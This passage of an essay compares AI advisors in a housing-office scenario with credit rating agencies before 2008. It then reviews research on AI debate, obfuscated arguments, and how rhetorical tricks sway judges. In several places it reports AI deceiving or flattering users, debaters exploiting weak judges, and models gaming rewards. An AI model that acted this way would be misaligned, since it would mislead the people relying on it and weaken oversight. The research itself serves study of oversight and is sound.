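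Published rules give outsiders a standard to hold a company to, but they probably do little until somebody tests for compliance. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, when the company released a sycophantic update because none of its release tests checked for sycophancy. The rule still made it easier to call the update a failure instead of a matter of taste, and OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process.

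Outside tests have shown that models differ in how much they flatter users and that training can change this, but the scores are fragile. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of a sycophancy benchmark, cites evidence that models' scores change substantially when the user phrases a claim as a question. It also points out that researchers usually let an AI do the scoring without checking that people would agree with it. Looking inside the model hasn't yet solved the measurement problem. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that had been nearly perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on models that ordinary approval training had taught to mislead people.

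Users can also leave. Anthropic promotes its assistant as ad-free, and OpenAI offers plans without ads, so both companies evidently think that some customers care. But an annoyed customer may leave over honest answers as readily as biased ones. The participants in Tang's experiment preferred the replies with hidden ads, and a councillor tired of hearing about complaints might prefer an advisor that stops mentioning them. Comparing rival advisors could help her notice what one leaves out. The warehouse worker has less choice if she uses the advisor on the city's website, because the city picked it, pays for it and wrote its instructions.

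## What did credit rating agencies do as interpreters of opaque securities before 2008?

Before 2008, investors bought trillions of dollars of mortgage securities that few of them could analyse. They relied on three credit rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, to judge how safe each one was. The sellers chose the agencies and paid for the ratings, much as the city chooses and pays for the advisor on its website.

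### Making safe claims out of risky loans

A mortgage-backed security gives its holder a share of the payments on a large pool of home loans. Banks divided each pool into claims of different priority, called tranches. The junior tranche takes the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only when the tranches below it have nothing left. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the effect of tranching with two loans, each of which either pays $1 or defaults and pays nothing.

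Each loan has a 10% chance of default. The junior claim pays $1 only if both loans pay, and the senior claim pays $1 unless both default. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails 10% × 10% = 1% of the time, so two risky loans have produced one fairly safe claim. If the loans always default together, it fails 10% of the time, and the bank has made nothing safer. In between, with a correlation of ρ, it fails with probability

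0.1 × 0.1 + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9.

If two loans each have a 10% chance of default, the chance that both default is 2.8% when the correlation between their defaults is 0.2, and 5.5% when it is 0.5. The same arithmetic applies to AIs when a housing office and its advisor both miss a mistake.

Correlation between the loans doesn't change the total risk. If the loans default independently, the junior claim fails 19% of the time and the senior claim 1%. If they default together, each claim fails 10% of the time, so the total is 20% in both cases. Someone can therefore estimate every loan's risk correctly and still be badly wrong about who will bear the losses. The agencies had learned their trade by rating the bonds of single companies, which never required them to estimate a correlation.

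Banks could also repeat the process by pooling the junior claims from two separate pools. Suppose each junior claim has a 19% chance of failing. A new senior claim on them fails only if both junior claims fail, which happens 3.6% of the time if the original pools are independent. A security made by slicing up a pool of debts is a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), and one made from slices of other CDOs is a CDO-squared.

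### Why buyers read the rating instead

To check a tranche, an investor had to judge thousands of borrowers, work out the order of payments and estimate how many loans would default together. Large-scale subprime lending, to people with poor credit records, was recent, so there was little history to go on. Most buyers looked at the rating instead. The agencies used the same letter scale as for company bonds, with AAA at the top, although the products were very different. Coval and colleagues report that about 60% of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of company bonds.

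Many buyers also had no choice about using ratings. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 US Senate subcommittee report, describes rules that required banks, insurers and pension funds to hold assets with AAA or investment-grade ratings (roughly, BBB− and above). International banking rules let a bank set aside half as much capital against an AAA security as against other investment-grade ones. Fund managers could buy a security whose rating they doubted, but often couldn't buy an unrated one they thought was safe. The report adds that, by some accounts, the three agencies issued about 98% of all ratings, and that the law barred the US markets regulator from judging the substance of their models.

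Investors had once paid for ratings themselves, by subscription. Around 1970 the agencies began charging the issuers instead.

### How a wrong assumption earned a top rating

Coval and colleagues simulated the securities on a more realistic scale, with 40 pools of 100 bonds. They gave each bond a 5% chance of default over five years and assumed that investors would recover half the value of a bond that defaulted. They set the correlation at 0.2 within a pool and at zero between pools. The safest 88% of each pool earned AAA, and the slice below it, which absorbed losses between 6% and 12%, earned the lowest investment grade. They then pooled the 40 slices with that lower rating into a CDO-squared, and the safest 94% of it earned AAA.

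Then they changed the assumptions while leaving the securities as they were. The table follows the CDO-squared's own middle slice.

| Correlation within a pool | Chance that a bond defaults | Rating the middle slice deserves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | AAA |
| 0.4 | 5% | B range, well into junk |
| 0.6 | 5% | C |
| 0.2 | 7.5% | BBB range |
| 0.2 | 10% | below the bottom of the scale |

The change from 5% to 7.5% would have moved the underlying bonds down by only two notches. In the last row, the slice also loses half its expected payoff. The top 88% of an ordinary CDO lost only about 0.01% of its expected payoff when the chance of default doubled, although its rating still fell. The danger came mostly from slicing twice, which banks did more and more. The share of CDOs, by value, that had other structured securities as collateral rose from 2.6% in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

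The simulation understates the real risk because it assumes that the pools are independent, while the real pools all depended on American house prices. In March 2007 an investment firm, First Pacific Advisors, asked Fitch on a conference call what was driving its ratings. Fitch named borrowers' credit scores and house prices that kept rising by a few per cent a year. The firm asked what would happen if prices fell by 1% to 2% a year for a long period. Fitch answered that its models would break down completely, and that at 2% the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches.

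The downgrades began that summer. In the first two weeks of July 2007, the agencies were still giving investment-grade ratings to more than 2,000 mortgage bonds and CDOs, according to the Center for Public Integrity. On 10 July, Moody's downgraded $5.2 billion of mortgage bonds, and S&P put $7.35 billion on watch for downgrade. Benmelech's *The Credit Rating Crisis* counts more than 11,000 downgrades of securities once rated AAA. In 2007 Merrill Lynch underwrote 30 AAA tranches of CDOs backed by such assets, and 27 of them ended up as junk. Investors who could hold only highly rated assets had to sell at the same time. Senate investigators called the mass downgrades the immediate trigger of the financial crisis, according to Insurance Journal (2011).

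### What the sellers' money bought

The agencies' annual revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex securities, according to a statement by Senator Carl Levin published by the Senate Homeland Security Committee. In July 2008 the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2008), reported after a ten-month examination of all three firms that none had comprehensive written procedures for rating these securities, and that they didn't always record why they had departed from their own models. One analyst complained to a colleague that the firm's model captured less than half of a deal's risk, but added that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it."

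The business was also concentrated among a few banks. According to SEC figures reported in CFO, a magazine for finance executives, 12 banks arranged 80% of a sample of 642 subprime mortgage deals, and 11 banks arranged 92% of 368 CDOs. A bank that brings dozens of deals a year can do Moody's much more harm by going elsewhere than a company that issues a bond every few years. Eric Kolchinsky, who ran the Moody's team that rated such CDOs, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up, that he had managed to refuse just one particularly questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

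Issuers could gain from choosing among raters even if every rater was honest, as a 2009 model by Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp shows. Suppose 70% of a deal deserves AAA, and each agency's estimate is equally likely to be 5 points too high or 5 points too low. A single agency's estimate averages 70%. If a bank asks two agencies and publishes the higher estimate, it gets 75% three times out of four and 65% otherwise, for an average of 72.5%. With three agencies, the average is 73.75%. For a simple security, where estimates are off by at most 1 point, asking two agencies adds at most half a point. Complexity therefore makes shopping for ratings worthwhile, and investors who don't allow for the selection will overpay. Before 2010, a bank could usually keep an unwelcome rating unpublished by paying a small fee to break the contract.

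The record suggests that agencies loosened their ratings to match each other's, as well as being picked by banks for favourable ones. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) examined 2,790 CDOs. If banks had only been shopping among strict raters, tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P should have been safer than those with a single rating. Investors evidently thought they were, since they accepted lower yields on them, but dual-rated tranches defaulted more often. For 716 of the deals, the paper also compares the two agencies' assumptions. Their estimates of default correlation for the same deal differed by 57% on average, yet their ratings were nearly always identical. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P typically allowed 7% more than its own model did. When S&P's model was the more lenient one, Moody's went 3.5% beyond its own.

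The agencies could learn a rival's position from bankers, who passed on whatever helped their case. Emails at S&P mentioned that being strict could lose it business. In May 2006, staff discussing a new version of the mortgage model had heard that their ratings could come out five notches behind Moody's, which would "kill your resi biz" (residential mortgage business), according to an exhibit from the Senate Homeland Security Committee.

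Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found something similar in company bonds, where ratings are simpler. They used Fitch's growth to measure competition, and reported in 2011 that as Fitch grew, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings that predicted default less well. Fitch also charged issuers, so issuers could threaten to take their business there.

### Bought ratings or honest mistakes?

S&P said in 2011 that it regretted failing to predict how fast and how far the housing market would fall, and that many others had failed too, according to HousingWire. A good deal of evidence supports this account of a shared mistake. Regulators tied bank capital to the ratings, and in 2005 a committee of central bankers concluded that conflicts of interest were no worse for these securities than for ordinary bonds, where the agencies' concern for their reputations kept them in line. Banks kept hundreds of billions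 of dollars of the securities on their own books, which suggests they did not know how bad they were. Moody's discovered that a software bug had given billions of dollars of securities an AAA rating. SEC staff searched more than two million emails and messages and found only a handful of damning ones.

To separate the two explanations, Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared one agency's model results for 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007 with the ratings it actually gave. If the model was wrong but the agency was honest, the ratings should roughly match the model results or differ from them in both directions. Instead, the agency departed upward from its model 84% of the time, which on average enlarged the AAA portion by 12.1 percentage points of the deal.

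Analysts can have legitimate reasons to overrule a model, such as an experienced manager or an insurance policy on the deal. Griffin and Tang found that such reasons explained very little of what the agency added to the AAA portion. The best predictor of a large addition was a small AAA portion under the model. In the fifth of deals where that portion was smallest, the model allowed 42.6% and the agency added 26.8 percentage points. Deals with larger additions later suffered worse downgrades, whereas one would expect the opposite if the analysts had known something the model didn't. Griffin and Tang's 2012 article reports the same pattern, with the additions growing over time.

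The agency also applied a looser standard than the one it published. Through March 2007, only 1.4% of the AAA tranches met its published default rate for AAA, and most met only the rate for AA. Griffin and Tang estimate that without the additions and the looser standard, the tranches sold as AAA would have been rated BBB on average and been worth about 20% less.

Honest error also mattered. In the fifth of deals that the model rated most favorably, it allowed 85.3% AAA and the agency added almost nothing. A correct model would surely have allowed much less. An incorruptible agency using the same model would still have rated a great deal of bad debt AAA. On the available numbers, I would attribute more of the damage to the model than to the departures from it, though Griffin and Tang had data from only one agency and nobody has a clean way to divide the blame.

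The two explanations are also linked. An agency that corrected its correlations would have had to shrink its AAA tranches and lose deals to rivals, so the agencies had little incentive to correct them. The Senate report charges that Moody's and S&P knew by 2006 that high-risk mortgages were going unpaid at an alarming rate and kept issuing top ratings. Rusch's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report* recounts that in January 2011 the commission's majority called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction." Four of the commission's ten members dissented from the report.

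### What changed afterwards

In 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the US Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. Moody's agreed to pay about $864 million in 2017. Neither admitted breaking the law, and the two settlements together were much less than the three agencies earned in 2007.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created an office at the SEC to examine the agencies every year and told federal regulators to take ratings out of their rules. Congress also tried to make the agencies liable for ratings quoted in a prospectus, but the agencies refused to let issuers quote them. Sales of new asset-backed securities stalled, and within days the SEC suspended its requirement that their prospectuses include ratings. The SEC also studied a plan for a board that would assign raters to structured deals, so that banks could no longer choose their own, but never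 set one up.

Issuers still pay for most ratings, and examiners still find familiar faults each year. According to Carrier Management (2013), examiners found in 2013 that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own methods, and that some firms let research analysts discuss fees with issuers.

The EU has supervised rating agencies since a 2009 regulation, and in 2013 it began requiring issuers of structured products to hire two of them. Griffin and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether a second rater helps when the issuer hires both. They recommend that agencies publish their main assumptions, their fees and every discretionary change to a rating.

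Han Xia studied a different kind of second rater in 2014, the Egan-Jones Rating Company, which investors pay instead of issuers. Egan-Jones began rating firms at different times, so Xia could compare S&P's ratings of a firm before and after Egan-Jones began covering it. Afterward, S&P's ratings followed the firm's credit risk more closely, and its rating changes carried more information. Xia attributes this to S&P's concern for its reputation once investors had an independent rating to compare. But Egan-Jones chose which firms to rate, so something else about those firms may explain part of the improvement. The result also may not apply to CDOs, which are harder to judge than company bonds. Being paid by investors doesn't guarantee good conduct either. In 2013 the SEC stripped Egan-Jones of its official status for rating governments and asset-backed securities for at least 18 months because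 of misstatements in its application.

### The comparison with AI advisors

A city pays for the advisor on its own benefits website, just as issuers paid for ratings. The city would like refusals to look reasonable, and the supplier would like the city to renew the contract. Explanations can be skewed without either of them asking for a false one, just as ratings could be skewed without bankers asking. A councillor with her own subscription is more like an investor before 1970, when investors paid for ratings. That system is often said to have ended because photocopiers let investors share ratings that only one of them had bought. An advisor's answers about her own committee's problems are harder to share, so subscriptions may survive better for AI, at least among people who can afford them.

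The councillor can check her advisor's claims more easily than investors could check ratings. Coval and colleagues give Fitch's estimates that 0.19% of AAA bonds and 0.89% of AA bonds default within ten years. If bonds default independently, an investor who held 100 AAA bonds for a decade would see no defaults 83% of the time. If the bonds were really AA, she would still see none 41% of the time, so she could wait ten years and learn little. In fact, tranches tend to default together in a slump, when it is too late. The housing office, by contrast, makes thousands of decisions a month, and caseworkers can rework 200 of them as a check. But if the councillor asks whether the office would cope with a recession that tripled the number of claims, her advisor's answer is as hard to check as an AAA rating was.

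No law makes her follow an advisor's answer, which is probably the most important difference. This difference could quietly disappear if the council's auditors began to accept a clean report from an approved AI advisor in place of caseworkers' reviews. The city would then have a reason to look for a lenient advisor, and the committee would have less reason to look at files. Congress was trying to undo something like this when it told regulators to stop relying on ratings, decades after the habit had formed.

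Suppliers could also tailor their work to pass an advisor's checks. Banks had free use of the agencies' rating software, so they could rearrange a deal until it just reached the grade they wanted. The firm that runs the city's agents could just as easily run draft refusal letters through the most popular chatbots and rewrite them until none flagged a problem, without improving the underlying decisions.

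Errors in the ratings stayed hidden while house prices rose, because almost any mortgage looks safe if the borrower can sell the house at a profit. Similarly, an AI advisor could miss overpayments for years, because claimants who are wrongly refused find out within days and may appeal, but those who are wrongly paid don't. Once someone notices the error, the developer can correct the advisor everywhere within days, as OpenAI did after an update made ChatGPT too flattering. Investors had no such remedy because they already owned the securities.

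The analogy between rating agencies and AI advisors is weakest where a person can argue with the advisor. An AAA rating was three letters with a report attached, while a claimant can ask a chatbot what it assumed, what would change its answer and where it got a figure, as often as she likes. When First Pacific called Fitch, a few questions exposed the weakness of the model within minutes. But few investors asked, and First Pacific already knew that everything depended on house prices. A councillor who has never heard of back pay may question her advisor at length and still not find the fault.

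Investors usually had a second opinion, since more than 80% of tranches in Benmelech's data had two or three ratings. But the bank picked the raters and could tell each one how generous the others had been. The warehouse worker can show her refusal letter to a second chatbot for free, and the city need never know which one she chose. The second chatbot may well repeat the first one's mistake, but nobody will have hired it because it agrees.

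## Would competing AI advisors keep one another honest?

The warehouse worker could also ask the second chatbot to attack the first one's explanation. Shulman wanted voters to trust rival models because the models agreed. This proposal relies instead on a rival that gains by exposing the first advisor's errors and omissions, so it doesn't require either advisor to be honest by nature.

### When rivals bring out the facts

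Economists have worked out when this should succeed. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies parties who can hide facts but cannot fake them. Suppose the firm that runs the city's agents knows what share of last year's refusals were wrong, and can either publish the audited figure or keep quiet. A firm with a 1% error rate would publish, since silence would make the councillor suspect a higher rate. The councillor would then take silence to mean more than 1%, so a firm with 2% would publish too, and the same reasoning applies to each higher rate. The councillor learns the truth from one self-interested firm, even without a rival.

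The decision-maker has to know that the undisclosed figure exists and what the firm wants, and she has to treat silence as bad news. If she doesn't, Milgrom and Roberts found, adding a competitor is not generally enough. It can be enough if the competitors' interests are sufficiently opposed, because any fact that matters then helps one of them, and that competitor will disclose it. It can also be enough if she is trying to serve the competitors' own welfare. In other cases she needs both competition and skepticism.

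All this assumes that the parties can't lie. Vaccari (2023) points out that people can often misreport information without much trouble. An AI can invent a plausible statistic with almost no effort, so the result applies to AI advisors only where they argue from payslips, logs and other records that someone can check.

Someone also has to look for the facts, and *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why an impartial investigator may do this badly. In its model, the investigator's pay can depend on the decision but not on how hard the investigator worked. In a simplified version, one search might show that the housing office is too harsh and another that it is too lenient, and each has a 60% chance of finding something. The councillor changes the rules if the evidence points one way, and leaves them alone if she sees no evidence or equally strong evidence on both sides.

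An investigator who earns a fee when the rules change has a 60% chance of earning it after one search. After both, the chance that exactly one succeeds is

2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%,

so the investigator does better to stop halfway. A fee for leaving the rules alone would be worse, since the investigator could earn it by doing nothing. Two advocates, each paid only when the decision goes their way, don't have this problem. If both search, each wins 24% of the time, and an advocate who doesn't search never wins. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the same line of research, finds that partisans also cost less to hire than impartial agents.

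The averaging mistake causes both wrongful refusals and overpayments, which makes the housing office a good case for two advocates. An AI paid when a refusal is overturned has a strong incentive to find the warehouse worker, but none to mention the man on £2,000 a month whom the office pays by mistake. A second AI, paid for finding overpayments, would look for him.

### Two biased advisors

When the advisors' claims can't be checked, the direction of their biases matters a lot. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999; journal version 2001) adds a second advisor to Crawford and Sobel's model. In the earlier example, the council could spend up to £1 million, and advice from a checking company that wanted £50,000 too much left the councillor with a typical error of £126,000.

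Now suppose the councillor first consults another advisor, from the firm that runs the housing agents, which wants her to spend £50,000 too little. Both advisors know the right amount, and the checking company's advisor hears the first one's figure. She follows the first figure unless the second is at least £100,000 higher, in which case she follows the second.

Suppose the right amount is £400,000. If the first advisor says £380,000, the checking company can reply with £480,000, and it will, because that is closer than £380,000 to the £450,000 it wants. The firm that wanted less spending then gets more than if its advisor had told the truth. If the first advisor says £400,000, the checking company gains nothing by objecting, since £500,000 is as far from what it wants as £400,000 is. The councillor therefore learns the exact amount whenever it is below £900,000. Above that, the second advisor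 cannot name a figure £100,000 higher, so she learns only that the amount is large and spends £950,000. Her typical error falls to about £9,000.

This improvement requires that the advisors know the right amount and that she knows the size and direction of each one's bias. If both lean the same way, she should listen only to the less biased one. In one of Krishna and Morgan's examples, converted to the council's terms, one advisor wants £25,000 too much and the other about £111,000 too much. Her typical error is £91,000 if she listens only to the first, and £157,000 in the best arrangement where both advisors influence her decision. If each wants to move her by £500,000 or more, in opposite directions, she learns nothing from either.

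If a councillor consults chatbots from two companies that both hope to keep the council as a customer, the chatbots may well be biased in the same direction. The extreme case of opposed advisors would be one that campaigns to abolish the automated office and one that defends it whatever it does.

### How AI debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a more structured contest, called debate. Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making statements, and a human judge decides which one wins and which loses. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is so, the best strategy for both AIs is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

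The claim is plausible because a lie about something large usually implies a lie about something small. Suppose the councillor asks how many of last year's 8,000 refusals were wrong. Advisor A says 600 and advisor B, correctly, says 450. A must then say how many were in the first 4,000 files and how many in the second. Since A's total is false, at least one of these figures is also false, and B picks the half it covers. A then splits that half again. After 13 rounds they are arguing about a single refusal, which a caseworker can check against the payslips and the policy in a few minutes, and A loses the debate if it is wrong about that file.

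The judge has settled a claim about 8,000 files by checking only one. Irving and colleagues compared debate to a class of problems in computer science, called PSPACE, whose full solutions can be far too long for anyone to write out. They also ran experiments with images of handwritten digits, which *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes.

Debate was meant mainly as a way of training AI. Once the AIs have learned to win, developers can skip the debate and give users only the answer. A councillor could then benefit from debate without reading one, but she would be trusting the judges who took part in the training and would have no argument to examine.

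### A flaw that nobody can find

In the example, B has to know the right count for every batch of files. Otherwise, B can be certain that A's total is wrong and still not know which half to challenge. In 2020 Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported the same problem when people debated physics questions under similar rules. A dishonest debater could build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

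The number RSA-2048 illustrates how a dishonest debater can hide a mistake. Mathematicians can quickly show that this 617-digit number is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can claim that it has no prime factor below some number X, and none between X and the number itself. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without learning something about the factors. The honest debater can tell the judge only that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about an honest proof.

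A judge might see through this trick, because a proof that the number isn't prime looks nothing like the two claims. Barnes and Christiano found the physics arguments harder to tell apart. If a 200-step argument contains one false step, a judge who checks ten steps at random will miss it 95% of the time.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why one can't simply require debaters to write out every step. An AI may reach its answer by a fairly short computation, but a version that a human could follow might be too long even for the AI to produce. A debate can follow only one path through such an argument, and the dishonest side can construct the argument so that nobody knows which path leads to the error.

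*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw in a dishonest argument. One AI, the prover, breaks the question into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover may then pick a claim and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

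For RSA-2048, the estimator can assign 50% to each half. A prover who doesn't know where the factors lie can't show that either estimate is wrong, and two claims at 50% don't support a conclusion that requires both to be true. Hiding the error from everyone no longer helps the prover, because the prover knows no more than the estimator.

The proof requires, among other conditions, that the conclusion not depend on small errors in the probabilities. If an honest argument has 200 steps that must all hold, and the estimator gives each step 99%, the estimated chance that they all hold is about 13%. A judge would struggle to tell whether 99% should have been 100%. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that still works if there is a little doubt about every step, and some true claims may not have one. The work is mathematical, so it doesn't show how real models would behave under these rules.

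### What happened when people were the judges

Most experiments compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it. The early results, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, depended heavily on whether the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. When they could, Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate beat consultancy, and Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and helped them more when the debaters were more persuasive. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text and found that it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

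Debate works better when the judge cannot see the text, because the debaters are then the judge's only source, and the judge learns something new from an accurate quotation by either of them. A councillor who has the refusal letters but not the logs is in much the same position. One who has every file but lacks the expertise to understand them is more like a judge in Kenton's experiments.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, such as whether cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. They questioned AIs running GPT-4o, which the researchers had given reference sources to cite, so the debaters again started with evidence that the judges lacked. The judges answered before and after each session.

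Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no such advantage; the debaters were simply more capable than the judges. Both were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and had 100 words a turn. The researchers recruited 507 people for several versions of the experiment, which covered ten subjects that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft. About half the judges began with a false general belief, for instance that supersonic aircraft never existed.

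| Judges | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Correct before a single advisor | Correct after a single advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, all | 63% | 70% | 61% | 60% |
| Mainstream views | 64% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Sceptics | 62% | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41% | 58% | 51% | 49% |

The single advisor in these studies argues for the wrong answer half the time, which makes it a harsher test than an ordinary chatbot would be, but it still shows what a misleading advisor can do. In the 140 sessions of Rahman's study where the judge began with the right answer and the advisor argued for the wrong one, the judge kept the right answer only 49% of the time. Among people with mainstream views, a debate turned a right answer into a wrong one in 9% of sessions, compared with 23% for the single advisor. For sceptics, the difference in accuracy between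 the two methods was not statistically significant.

The gain in Carro's experiment looks larger, but the judges started below 50%, and 58% is still not much better than tossing a coin. Five AI models that answered the same questions without debate were right 85% to 93% of the time. People would have done much better by asking one of those models than by judging the debates, provided that the model answered honestly. So debate is a poor substitute for a good advisor that people can trust, and its value lies in cases where they can't trust the advisor.

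Carro and colleagues also came close to testing whether the judges had understood anything. After a debate about one claim, they asked some judges about a different claim on the same subject. These judges were right 58% of the time, and the researchers could not rule out guessing.

Two other findings could help a committee. Judges who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time, so less confident judges could pass their cases to a caseworker. Combining several judges' independent votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%, while letting judges discuss the debate added nothing. Councillors might therefore do better to write down their verdicts before the committee talks, although the judges in the study were strangers on the internet with no party loyalty to consider.

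Using another AI as the judge would be cheaper, but the results were inconsistent. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79% and that of Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues also had groups of seven AI judges deliberate after giving some of them false beliefs. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 17% of the time and a wrong one only 9% of the time. When the group mixed different models, minority judges gave up a right answer 11% of the time and a wrong one 28% of the time. Deliberation seems to work better among models with less in common.

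### Does persuasion favour the truth?

An honest debater would have the advantage if people were moved mainly by good evidence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models in conversations with nearly 77,000 people about 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both methods worked by getting the models to use more information, but where they increased persuasiveness, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

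The 2026 study *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI with professional canvassers, the winners of a persuasion tournament and world championship debaters. The AI was more persuasive, even when the humans chose their topics, researched them in advance and could win £1,000. After practising against the AI, the experts could match it only when it was limited to human writing speed and message length. Its advantage seems to come from how many facts and figures it can produce quickly.

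In both projects the AI argued without an opponent, and an opponent might point out that a figure was false. But refuting a claim takes longer than making one. If a debater makes ten claims in a turn and three are false, the opponent may use its whole turn on those three and never present its best evidence. Carro's limit of 100 words a turn prevents some of this, and a city that held such debates would need a similar limit.

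*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an opponent is enough to protect the judge from rhetorical tricks. In the experiment, 369 people tried to identify the culprit in a detective story they had not read, after two AIs debated the question using the story's text. In most of the debates, one side used a trick: extra length, professional-sounding jargon, fallacious reasoning, or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's view. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Extra length had the largest estimated effect, about 11 points, though no trick's effect was statistically significant on its own.

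Only 30% of the participants could say which side had used a trick, and those who could were less likely to vote for that side. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not be the cause of this difference, because there were only four stories and the honest side went first in the same two throughout, so those two may have been easier.

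Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so 8.6 points probably overstates the effect of an average trick. They also instructed the models to use these tricks. The evidence is mixed on whether models would learn them unprompted. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which debaters trained with a weaker AI judge learned to exploit its weaknesses, and another in which training by debate made models less likely to game their rewards than a standard method did.

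Judges might do better if they relied more on physical evidence. Participants whose explanations focused on it were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on things like motive. But careful people may be more likely to look at physical evidence, so telling everyone to do so might not work as well. In the housing office, this would mean asking each side for the payslip or log entry behind its claim before listening to the rest.

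### A critic for the housing office

The city could set up a permanent AI critic to argue against the office's account whenever the committee reviews it. Similarly, many US states have a consumer advocate, often funded by a charge on the utilities, who argues against electric utilities when they ask to raise their prices.

Whoever pays for the critic should not be able to replace it for winning. If the housing department chooses the critic each year, it has the same reason to pick a mild one that banks had to pick a generous rating agency. The council could instead pay for results, say £100 for every error that a caseworker confirms. With 550 undetected errors in 10,000 claims, that would cost at most £55,000. But a critic with nothing to lose would object to all 10,000 decisions, and the caseworkers would have to redo every claim. If the critic paid £10 for each objection that failed, it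 would gain only from objections with more than a 1 in 11 chance of success, since

100 × 1/11 = 10 × 10/11.

The critic also needs the city's logs, because neither side can prove much from the refusal letters alone. The city would have to give both sides the same access. If it withheld the log for a claim, the councillor could apply Milgrom and Roberts's logic and count the claim as an error. That works only if she knows the log exists, so the council would need a rule about which records the agents must keep.

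Even with the records, a critic that averages deposits, as the estimating agent does, could criticize how the office counts overtime without questioning the averaging, because telling an AI to disagree makes it look for faults but doesn't change what it considers a fault.

Participants in these experiments had to hear both sides, and Liu's had to mark every turn as read before they could vote. In ordinary life the claimant will ask one chatbot, and a councillor who campaigned for the automated office may prefer an advisor that praises it. Debates also take time. Rahman's sessions took about 11 minutes each, so judging a debate on each of 10,000 claims would take one person more than 1,800 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. Debates make more sense for a few large questions, such as why refusals are rising, and in settings where opponents already meet. A council committee has members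 from rival parties, and each party could bring its own advisor.

The two sides may also have very different amounts of computing power. Kulveit doubts personal representatives because states and companies will have stronger ones, and the same doubt applies to critics. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their rules so that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, which does little for a charity that has a hundredth as much. A word limit evens out how much the judge reads from each side, but not how much computation each side uses to prepare its arguments. OpenAI gave free computing power to the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who were investigating its agents, but a critic can't count on such an offer.

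The imbalance matters more for some questions than for others. A critic who has the warehouse worker's payslip needs almost no computing power to win the argument about her claim. But if the firm that runs the agents submits a 300-page analysis of why refusals are rising, the critic may need a lot of computing power to find the error, and the firm could have a second analysis ready before the critic finishes checking the first.

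## Why do fluent AI explanations feel like understanding?

A councillor faced with a 300-page analysis of the housing office will probably ask her AI advisor for a two-page summary. If the summary is easy to follow, she may think she understands why refusals are rising when she doesn't, even if every sentence is true. People have an illusion of understanding when they feel they understand something better than a test shows they do. Psychologists were studying this long before people could ask chatbots for explanations.

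### Zips and housing offices

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil taught people to use a seven-point scale for rating their understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep levels. The participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they next wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. In variations of this experiment, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain an item than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

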